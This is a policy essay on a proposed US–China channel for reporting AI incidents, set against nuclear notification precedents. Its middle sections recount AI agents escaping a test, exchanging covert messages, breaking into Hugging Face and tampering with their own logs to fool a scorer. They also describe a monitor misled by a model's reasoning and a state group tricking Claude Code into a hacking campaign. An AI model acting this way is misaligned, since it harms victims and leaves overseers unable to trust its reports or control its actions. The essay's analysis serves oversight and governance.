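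By his account, each government would promptly warn the other about incidents involving its own models. This is narrower than the 1971 agreement, which also covers unexplained incidents and unidentified objects. Such a channel would not clearly cover an attack by an AI system that neither government recognised.

EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) that Bessent did not give a start date or explain how officials would handle an alert.

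Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips for China just before the meeting. In September, Xiao had advised against new restrictions shortly before a dialogue because they make technical cooperation harder.

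At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) treats this as a difference in approach to governing AI. That difference need not block a bilateral channel, because a promise to send warnings does not regulate anyone's models.

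The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the account comes from an interview Bessent gave CNBC after returning from Shenzhen, and "involved" is vague. It could describe an officer who chooses each target or one who only switches the system on. Jiang wanted a shared definition to resolve this ambiguity.

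### What the two governments have not defined

As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working. Official descriptions of which incidents it would cover have varied. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, the joint announcements a few days later gave no threshold, and by November he was referring to "serious" incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

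The nuclear agreements settled more of these points, though some only years after 1971.

| Point to settle | Nuclear agreements | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A possible detonation or unexplained warning that could lead to war; certain missile launches | "Serious" incidents, with no published definition |
| Operator | The hotline for urgent messages; risk reduction centres for launch notices | No agency named |
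| Deadline | Immediately for accidents and warnings; 24 hours ahead for long-range launches since 1988 | Prompt warning, with no time limit |
| Contents | An agreed procedure for urgent notices since 1976; date, launch area and impact area for launches since 1988 | Nothing published |
| Follow-up | Make the weapon harmless; consult if both agree | Nothing published |
| Legal form | Signed agreements | Parallel announcements |

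The missing terms may exist but be unpublished. The 1976 protocol on urgent nuclear notices seems to have stayed secret for decades, and officials could reasonably want to keep contact details and message formats confidential. The AI channel is also little more than two months old, while the 1971 agreement took about 17 months from Semenov's first list to the signing.

Secrecy would cause more problems for AI, however. In 1971 the people who had to report an accident up the chain of command were soldiers, and their governments could order them to do it. An AI company cannot prepare to report incidents if it doesn't know which ones count or which office to tell. The governments would need to publish which incidents trigger a notification, or at least tell the companies, even if they kept the rest private.

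### Judging the channel

Lonergan bases her case for treating the channel as a confidence-building measure on the two governments' mixed motives. Both see AI as central to their rivalry and want its military advantages, so neither is likely to accept limits on it now. But both also worry about how AI might affect nuclear stability. She cites a 2021 Chinese position paper that warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalation. China's leaders also worry that AI might threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

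A communication channel fits these motives because it does not require either country to slow down or change which of them is ahead. An arms control agreement would need a way to check compliance, and the two governments have not found one for AI. A channel can be useful without one, as long as it delivers a true message in time to a recipient who has some reason to believe it.

This seems the right standard, but if nobody expects the channel to restrain anyone, its supporters could call it a success merely because it exists. The 1971 agreement shows how hard it can be to judge success later, since after 55 years there is still no public evidence that either side sent a formal urgent notice under Article 2 or 3. A fairer test would be whether the US and China regularly exchange practice messages, and whether they notify each other when an incident plainly qualifies.

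Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the mechanism would be the first between the two countries specifically for AI crises, and that they need to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities but don't need to trust each other first. Named contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures would help them establish facts and intentions early. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expects substance only after the two countries have built some trust. Sun's view fits the Cold War record better, because Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other when they still had very little trust in each other.

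Sceptics mostly doubt that anyone will use the channel. China has a poor record of answering calls in a crisis, and nothing in the plans so far would make an official in Beijing more willing to answer an AI line than a military one. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agrees that the channel is an easily achievable confidence-building measure but questions whether the two governments will use it effectively. He also expects it to do little to reduce competition, because companies in both countries will keep pressing for an advantage.

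Lim and Kok identify a more basic gap in the proposal, its lack of a role for private companies. Bessent and He can agree on a telephone line between their governments, but the first person to learn of a serious AI failure will probably be an engineer at a company, and nothing they have announced requires that company to tell either government.

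## Who can see an AI incident, and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI saw one of the company's AI agents exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. About six weeks later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its models until a week after it ended, by which time Hugging Face had already announced it. A US promise to report such incidents "immediately" would have achieved nothing during that week, because nobody yet knew whose models were responsible.

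### What each company knew, and when

OpenAI's August technical report describes two more missed chances after the one in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and knocked it out. The next day responders found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, tightened its security and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July.

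According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in use in May. The Sandia physicist Carl Carlson encountered the same problem inside the US government in 1959.

The models then got out of their test environment again. The table follows the dates in OpenAI's report.

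| Date | Event | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 July | The models reach the internet | Unaware | Unaware |
| 11–13 July | They break into Hugging Face's systems | Unaware | Detects the intrusion around the end of this period |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | Learns of it, but not of its own role | An AI agent system attacked it, model unknown |
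| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data is affected | Thinks it may be a victim | No change |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity in OpenAI's network | Its agents have misbehaved, with no apparent link to Hugging Face | No change |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | Its models were probably responsible | The same |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | | |

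Hugging Face guessed in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available one. The disclosure did not mention the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own test. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026).

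OpenAI made the connection on 20 July almost by accident. Its investigators had found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored, and they asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

The alert on 19 July was also lucky, because agents triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own network, which played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. If the agents had left that network alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face's investigators traced the server name.

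Accounts differ on some of the dates. Hugging Face's timeline, summarised by Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the start of the attack to 9 July, whereas OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11 July. The two companies probably chose different starting points. A timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, based on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, puts OpenAI's first call to Hugging Face on 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

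The disagreement about who discovered the escape matters more. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own security team had found the activity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI staff did not realise their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI's statement is accurate about the alert of 19 July but omits that it came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

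The agents' own behaviour made the records harder to trust. OpenAI asked two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. The groups identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and found that about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the agents spent much of their effort trying to convince an automated scoring system that they had not cheated on the test, partly by tampering with the logs of their own actions. Investigators also depend on logs, and the agents, unlike a damaged warhead, could alter their own records.

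### Incidents that the victims never noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at a testing contractor, Irregular, had given it to them. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic tried to contact the three victims on 27 July and reached two, neither of which had noticed anything.

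The search had missed a fourth incident, from January. Nobody at Anthropic knew about it for roughly seven months, until the company found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Greg Casar, a US congressman, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught these incidents (Casar 2026). That seems fair about the systems it had at the time. Anthropic has since built monitors that it says reliably catch such behaviour as it happens. But a different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed one of the July cases when Anthropic tried it. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning misled the monitor.

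Meta disclosed a similar intrusion in August, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

### What instruments reveal about nuclear events

Besides missile launches, countries can detect other nuclear events abroad without anyone's permission. Satellites pick up the flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, seismometers thousands of kilometres away record the shock of an underground test, and air filters catch radioactive particles that drift across borders.

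These particles exposed the Chernobyl disaster. A reactor at the Soviet power station exploded early on 26 April 1986, and Moscow told no foreign government. On the morning of 28 April, a worker set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. The plant's managers first suspected their own reactor. Within hours, readings from elsewhere in Scandinavia, the mix of radioactive substances and the wind direction pointed to a reactor accident in the Soviet Union. When Swedish diplomats asked Moscow, officials said they had no information. That evening, almost three days after the explosion, the Soviet news agency TASS published a few sentences admitting an accident.

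Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The government concerned must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. The convention does not require notice of accidents with nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily.

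Sweden could already detect nuclear accidents abroad before the convention, and the new duty was credible partly because a government that ignored it would probably be found out. But a government may not admit to an accident even after others detect it. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia has never accepted that one of its plants released it. Some nuclear accidents also stay hidden because little radioactive material escapes abroad. A tank of radioactive waste exploded near Kyshtym, also in the Urals, in 1957, and the Soviet government did not officially acknowledge it until 1989.

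Most AI incidents are more like the Kyshtym explosion, which the Soviet Union was able to conceal, than Chernobyl, which released radiation that other countries detected. The evidence of the July intrusion was in the private logs of OpenAI, Hugging Face and a few other companies. Sweden took less than a day to work out roughly where the Chernobyl radiation came from, but Hugging Face still could not identify the model a week after the attack ended, even though it had the attacker's full action log.

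### When a government will report

A simple rule helps to explain why visibility affects candour. A government that knows about an incident will report it if

*D* < *p* × *H*

where *D* is the cost of disclosure, *p* is the chance that others will find out anyway, and *H* is the cost of being caught hiding it. The first cost includes embarrassment, lawsuits and whatever the report reveals about a country's weaknesses. The second includes lost trust and possibly retaliation. The figures below are invented, and the two costs are the same in every row so that only the chance of discovery changes.

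| Incident | *D* | *p* | *H* | *p* × *H* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental nuclear explosion | 20 | 95% | 100 | 95 | Report |
| AI intrusion that the victim detects | 20 | 50% | 100 | 50 | Report |
| AI intrusion that no outsider notices | 20 | 5% | 100 | 5 | Stay silent |

With these values, the government reports whenever the chance of discovery is above 20%. For a nuclear explosion, the incentive to report would be stronger than in the table, since hiding one could lead to war.

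The net harm from disclosure, *D*, can also be negative. Suppose a runaway American AI system attacks Chinese military networks. If the embarrassment of admitting it would do Washington 20 units of harm, and avoiding a retaliatory strike is worth 50, then *D* is −30, and Washington should report the attack even if Beijing would never have traced it. So the incentive to hide is strongest for incidents that harm a private company or nobody in particular, and weakest for those most likely to start a war. This is probably the best reason to expect an AI incident channel to work when it matters most.

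Google's conduct in 2026 fits the rule well. The company knew in July that its model had broken into real companies' systems, but said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked about it in September, as Willison (2026) noted. Google explained its silence by saying that the model had done no harm and had stopped once it recognised that a target was real. OpenAI also kept quiet for weeks about a separate incident in which its agents had taken over a German wiki site to exchange messages, according to Nolan (2026). By contrast, it admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion the day after finding out, when the victim already had the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

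Anthropic fits less well, because it disclosed intrusions that the victims had not noticed. Perhaps it expected the news to leak, since several outside organisations would soon know. OpenAI's admission nine days earlier had also made such a disclosure less damaging, and Anthropic may have valued a reputation for openness. Chernobyl is the opposite exception, because Moscow said nothing until Sweden asked, even though other countries were almost certain to notice such a large release of radiation. Officials may underestimate the chance of discovery, or be too slow or frightened to act on it.

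For now, the law does little to discourage companies from staying silent about AI incidents. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the July intrusion, according to Booth, because the California and New York laws cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that European reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the intrusion.

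The rule also works only if the government knows about the incident, and it may well not when a private company runs the system. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the company notices the incident in time, a 50% chance that it then tells its government, and a 70% chance that the government tells its rival. The rival would hear about 21% of incidents. Even if the government always told its rival, the figure would rise to only 30%. For a missile launch, the chance that the government knows is close to 100%.

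### Raising the chance of discovery

Better detection by victims would make it riskier for a developer to hide an incident, and may also alert a developer that has missed one. Hugging Face was unusually well equipped. It used AI to find the attack in its security data and to reconstruct within hours what the agents had done. But the commercial AI models it tried first refused much of the work, because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company switched to a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that it could run on its own computers. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models under a programme for trusted defenders. Developers could approve other likely victims, such as hospitals and power companies, for such access before an incident, though many of them would still have far less expertise than Hugging Face.

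Cloud providers and other online services often hold the missing evidence. OpenAI's agents used accounts on four outside services during the intrusion, and one of those accounts appeared in both companies' investigations. A provider that saw the same account in two cases could connect them sooner. But providers may stop an incident without learning who caused it. In one of the Anthropic cases, a public software library's security system removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude uploaded it, but Anthropic did not find out until its own review in July. Providers also have to respect customers' privacy, and a Chinese cloud company would be far more likely to report what it saw to Beijing than to Washington.

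Outside evaluators can examine a developer's systems if the developer lets them. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes the limited access that METR and Redwood had. OpenAI gave three researchers six days to examine more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message board entries. It set the period they could study, did not give them the main model, and provided much of the data only near the end. They had so much to read that they relied on one of the OpenAI models involved in the incident to help analyse it. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

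Anthropic agreed to something closer to this. METR's investigation at Anthropic was to last at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who could share confidential information. Preparing the files for METR led Anthropic to find the January incident before METR had begun reading. Government testers can also discover incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

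Employees usually know before outsiders do. An OpenAI staff member anonymously told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. Willison presumed that a tip had prompted the newspaper's questions to Google. Legal protection for whistleblowers would make such tips more likely, and the threat of investigation can have a similar effect. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that by late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

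Chinese companies face much less pressure of this kind from the press, legislators or courts. Beijing can therefore learn about many American failures from the news, as Brezhnev seems to have learned about the 1979 NORAD alarm. Washington has fewer ways to learn about Chinese failures. American officials may come to feel that they are giving more information than they receive, even if both governments follow the same rules.

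Intelligence agencies could narrow this gap by intercepting messages or recruiting people inside a company. But a government that learns of an incident by spying may keep quiet to protect its source, as the United States did with the wreck of K-129. Spying does little to encourage the other side to be candid unless that side expects to be confronted with what was found.

### Reports that nobody can check

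Even if none of this works very well and governments have to rely mostly on self-reports, the reports could still be worth having. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led directly to Anthropic's review, which found three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. The disclosure was useful without being verified because other developers learned from it what kind of failure to look for.

A report also makes an incident easier to check afterwards. Hugging Face could not identify its attacker on its own, but once OpenAI described what it had found, the two companies matched their evidence the same day. A government that received an AI incident notice could likewise compare it with evidence from its own networks, even if it could not have found the incident without help.

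Early self-reports are often wrong, which is a reason to treat them as provisional. India's first explanation of the BrahMos launch was wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, the company said that it should have avoided such strong claims and that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness.

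When no one checks the reports, the other side learns very little from silence. A year without notices from Beijing could mean that China had no serious incidents, failed to detect them, or hid them.

When a government admits that the AI system behind an attack was its own, the other side has good reason to believe it, because the admission is damaging. But the other side has to take on trust any claim that nobody ordered the attack, since a government that had ordered it would say the same thing.

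## Deciding whose AI incident it is

Under the 1971 agreement, "the Party whose nuclear weapon is involved" must try to make the weapon safe. The negotiators did not need to define that phrase, because every American and Soviet warhead belonged to one of the two governments. The duty to notify depended less on ownership. But in Bessent's description of the AI channel, each government reports incidents involving its own models, so someone must first decide whose model it is.

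That can be difficult even when only two countries are involved. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the agency's address for cybersecurity tips from the public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Staff found the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

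An American company's AI agent broke into an Australian government system, and the company told the victim directly, through an inbox meant for the public. If a treaty had required whichever government learned of the incident first to notify the other, Australia might well have had to notify the United States.

### Four rules for one incident

Suppose an American company trains a model and runs it in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. A Chilean security consultant in Santiago uses the model as an agent to test a client's network. The agent strays beyond that network and shuts down a Chinese port's computers. Officials in Beijing suspect an American attack.

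| Rule | Who must notify China | What that government probably knows |
|---|---|---|
| Place of training | United States | What the company tells it |
| Place of operation | United Arab Emirates | Very little, since data centre staff do not normally see what a customer's agent is doing |
| Nationality of the operator | Chile | Nothing, unless the consultant comes forward |
| First government to know | Nobody, if China learns first; China would notify the others | That something has happened, but perhaps not who is behind it |

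Assigning an incident to the country where the model was trained is the most natural choice for a channel between Washington and Beijing, because American and Chinese companies train most of the leading models. In this example the company also runs the model, so it can check its logs and cut the consultant off. It could do neither if the consultant had downloaded a copy.

Giving the duty to notify to the country where the AI runs would put it where somebody can switch the machines off. But companies can move work between data centres quickly, and parts of one agent may run in several countries. The Emirates and Chile are also outside the US–China channel, and neither government could rely on its own companies to report incidents to it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists both among eight jurisdictions with no duty to report serious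 incidents caused by general-purpose AI.

Assigning an incident by the operator's nationality makes some sense when the operator uses AI to commit a crime. But nationality is often the slowest fact to establish, because the account may be in a false name. It is least relevant when the operator has lost control of the AI, because the operator's intentions then explain little of what happened.

The fourth rule needs no attribution. Beijing would tell Washington that an unidentified AI system was attacking a port, much as Article 3 requires a government to report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems. Existing law fits this rule fairly well because it already relies on victims to report. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) concludes that a victim's duty to report a breach is the same whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent,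 but that it is less clear who answers for what the agent did. The main weakness is that a government can deny that it knew about an attack or avoid finding out. A victim that suspects the other government may also prefer not to disclose what it has detected.

The best answer is probably to split the duty as Article 2 does. Any government that learns of a serious incident would notify the other, and whichever government can get the system stopped would have to try. In the port example, Beijing would send the first message and Washington would call the company. Both governments might sometimes report the same incident, but that would do little harm.

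Officials can also decide that an incident is serious before they know whose it is. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes tests such as whether containing the incident requires international coordination, and whether a near miss has revealed a fault that affects other systems. Neither test depends on finding an owner. The fault might even appear in several companies' models at once. The survey of twenty jurisdictions found that every reporting duty requires one company or public body to report on what it controls, so nobody has to report that the fault is shared.

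### When a government answers for a company

A government may have to report an incident for which it is not responsible. The usual guide to responsibility is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. International courts often rely on these articles, although they are not a treaty.

Under the articles, a state is responsible for its own organs, including its armed forces, even when they disobey orders. The commission's commentary cites a case in which two Mexican officers shot a French citizen named Caire after failing to extort money from him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their official status and the means it gave them. By the same reasoning, a government would be responsible for a military AI agent that did more than its commanders intended. Legal scholar Magdalena Pacholska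 argues that military AI raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility. That seems right for deciding whose act it is, but the commanders' intentions may still affect whether the state broke a particular rule.

A state is legally responsible for a private company's conduct if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, but not merely because the company is based there. The usual test for control is strict. When Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, the rebels it financed, the International Court of Justice held that heavy subsidies were not enough and that the United States would have needed effective control of the particular operations. A later war crimes tribunal accepted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed forces, but it was deciding a different kind of question.

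Owning a company does not make a state responsible for the company's conduct either, unless the government uses its ownership to bring about that conduct. China would therefore not automatically be responsible for the conduct of a state-owned AI company, nor would the United States for that of a company that sells it software. If a government hires a company to hack one network and the company's agent also breaks into another, the government's responsibility for the second break-in depends on whether it was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it.

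No government in the port example would be responsible for the agent's conduct, but each might be responsible for failing to prevent the harm. States have a duty to make reasonable efforts at prevention, which lawyers call due diligence, and they can meet it even if those efforts fail. The commission explains that a state is not responsible for the seizure of a foreign embassy by private individuals, but it is responsible if it does not take all necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it. An article in Just Security, an online legal journal, says that states "arguably" owe similar care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory, whether the harm comes from malfunction or misuse.

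The most useful precedent for notification is a 1949 International Court of Justice ruling on naval mines. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and dozens of sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. An equivalent rule for AI would require a government to warn the victims once it knew that a system on its territory was attacking them, regardless of who had built or directed the system.

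However, governments disagree about how far due diligence binds them in cyberspace, and a government's knowledge would be harder to prove. The court inferred Albania's knowledge partly from the country's close watch on its coast, but few governments watch private data centres that closely.

### Open, stolen and borrowed models

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can run and alter a copy. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot harmed patients, the American developer might never learn of the harm and could not shut the chatbot down. A rule based on where the model was trained would make the United States responsible for reporting an incident it had no way to detect. China would have the same problem more often because, as the Center for American Progress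 notes, open release is central to its AI strategy.

The country where a model was trained would still have something useful to report if the fault lay in the model itself. Suppose a Chinese developer discovers that its open model ignores orders to stop under certain conditions. China could warn other governments about the flaw without tracking every copy, and the governments of the countries where people run those copies would handle any incidents.

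If a model is stolen, the victim will probably know first and should report the theft before anyone uses the copy. The 1985 understanding on nuclear incidents involving terrorists rested on a similar concern about weapons in unknown hands. But the developer's government may suspect the government it would have to notify. If Chinese agents had taken the weights, notifying China would reveal that the United States had discovered the theft. Karson and Koh's proposal to exclude clearly hostile acts by states makes sense once the thief has been identified, but in the first days nobody may know who the thief is.

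A government can also use a foreign company's model without stealing it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

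The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and prepare to exploit it, and a human then took two to ten minutes to review the result and approve the attack. Claude sometimes made up findings, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

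Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, so this was not a loss of control, regardless of how much of the work Claude did. If the group belonged to the Chinese state or acted on its instructions, China would be responsible for the operation under the 2001 articles. The operation would not be attributable to the United States just because the model was American.

The four notification rules give strange results here. A rule based on place of training would require Washington to notify Beijing of what may have been Beijing's own spying. A rule based on nationality would require Beijing to report itself, which it obviously would not do. The organisations under attack needed a warning more than either government did, and Anthropic says it notified the authorities and, where appropriate, those affected.

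The attribution is also less certain than the technical account. Anthropic does not explain in its report how it linked the group to the Chinese state. MITRE, an American nonprofit that catalogues cyberattacks, describes the attacker more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". A victim that identified only the model might have blamed the United States.

### Confession or cover story

A government that receives a notice may misread it as a confession or as a cover story for a deliberate attack. American and Chinese officials have experienced both misreadings.

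In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. The American plane landed on the island, where China detained the crew. To secure their release, the US ambassador signed a letter saying that Washington was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the plane's landing without permission. American officials insisted that the letter was not an apology, but Chinese state media presented it as one. A country that receives notice of an AI incident could likewise present it as an admission of fault, however the notice is worded.

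Two years earlier, American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington said it had picked the target by mistake, and it later paid compensation, but Beijing never accepted the explanation. Karson and Koh note that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after both incidents.

AI makes an accident a more believable cover story for a deliberate attack. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, blaming an attack on an escaped test might have sounded absurd. Now a government planning an attack could copy that story. It could even set up a genuine test with weak barriers and let the agents escape and carry out the attack.

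How much a denial is worth depends on how often a guilty government would make it. Suppose officials in Beijing think an attack is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate, and that Washington would always say "nobody ordered this" after an accident. If *q* is the chance that Washington would say the same after a deliberate attack, then the chance that the attack was an accident, given the message, is

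1 / (1 + *q*)

If Washington would always lie, *q* is 1 and the chance of an accident stays at 50% after the message. If it would lie only one time in five, the chance rises to 83%.

Governments can lower *q* by making it less worthwhile to pass off an attack as an accident. A notice is more convincing if the sender stops the attack at once, gives the victim the means to remove the agent and pays for the damage. A government that wanted the attack to succeed would be reluctant to stop it or help remove the agent. Repetition should also count against the sender, since a third reported accident involving the same rival's power grid is much less believable than the first.

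A government also remains legally responsible for its own military and intelligence agencies even if it says "our AI did it", for the reasons the Caire case illustrates. That excuse works better when a private company is involved, so a government might be tempted to run its attacks through one and keep the instructions informal.

### Notices without blame

A clause stating that a notice admits no fault is the simplest protection against the first misreading. The 2001 articles already support this. A state can make private conduct its own by acknowledging and adopting it, as Iran did after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, but the commission's commentary distinguishes adoption from merely acknowledging that something happened. So Washington could tell Beijing that an American company's agent had attacked the port without making the attack an act of the United States.

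Payment on similar terms also has a precedent. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada, and in 1981 Moscow paid Canada C$3 million without admitting liability.

Such a clause could not stop state media from calling the notice a confession. It also could not change the fact that the sender now knows about the attack, which makes it harder to defend doing nothing afterwards. A promise between governments might not protect a company from lawsuits either. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, says OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law for now treats an agent's break-in very differently. While the law remains unsettled, company lawyers will be wary of any document that identifies the agent as the company's.

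Karson and Koh's rule against attribution would work well for technical facts, such as which accounts an agent is using and how to block it. It works less well for deciding which incidents belong in the channel, because officials cannot exclude state-backed attacks without first attributing them. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the 2025 campaign. It would be better to send a notice while the cause is unknown and move the matter elsewhere if evidence of a state's involvement appears. The rule should also allow a government to say "we did not order this", because that accuses nobody.

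The two governments could then examine the evidence together, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July. Services Australia's security team and specialist testers confirmed the weakness in its portal five days after OpenAI's email, so the agency did not have to take the company's word for it.

Rival governments would share much less. Full logs could reveal unknown software flaws, private customer data and intelligence agencies' methods. After the BrahMos accident, Pakistan never got the joint investigation it wanted. Governments might accept a narrower exchange of account names, server addresses and digital fingerprints of files, which could often establish which system carried out an attack. It would be much weaker evidence that nobody had ordered the attack, because a staged escape could leave the same traces on the victim's computers as a real one. Any written order to stage an escape would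 be in the sender's own files.

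## How quickly an AI incident must be reported

A notice is most useful if it arrives while the other government is still deciding how to respond. Whether it arrives in time depends on how fast the event causes harm, how long the event takes to discover, and how long the message takes to reach the other capital.

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and satellites detect the launch within minutes, which leaves a little time to send a message. Automated cyber defences could exchange attacks within seconds. One of the intrusions by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for months, and a stolen model or a hidden flaw might too.

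No government could send a notice in time to prevent an exchange of attacks that lasts seconds, but a notice could still influence what people do next. Leaders will probably take hours or days to decide whether to retaliate, unless the attack affects nuclear command systems.

### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China set up a presidential telephone link in 1998 and a line between their defence ministries in 2008, and later added a hotline for space, according to RSIS (2023), a Singaporean school of international studies. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, also mention a 2016 hotline on cybercrime, which is probably the closest of these in subject to an AI channel.

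The defence line normally requires 48 hours' notice of a call, but a 2015 annex, published by the University of Southern California, lets either side request one in a crisis without advance notice. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, and either can propose a stand-in if the right official is unavailable. The annex is voluntary, and under it the call should be completed "preferably within 48 hours" of the request. Even a call that followed the rules could therefore come two days after an incident.

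In practice, Chinese officials have often refused or delayed calls in a crisis:

- **1999.** After the Belgrade embassy bombing, President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days.
- **2001.** After the Hainan collision, the Chinese Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador, by Freeman and McFarland's account. Pacific Forum (2022) puts the silence at 24 hours.
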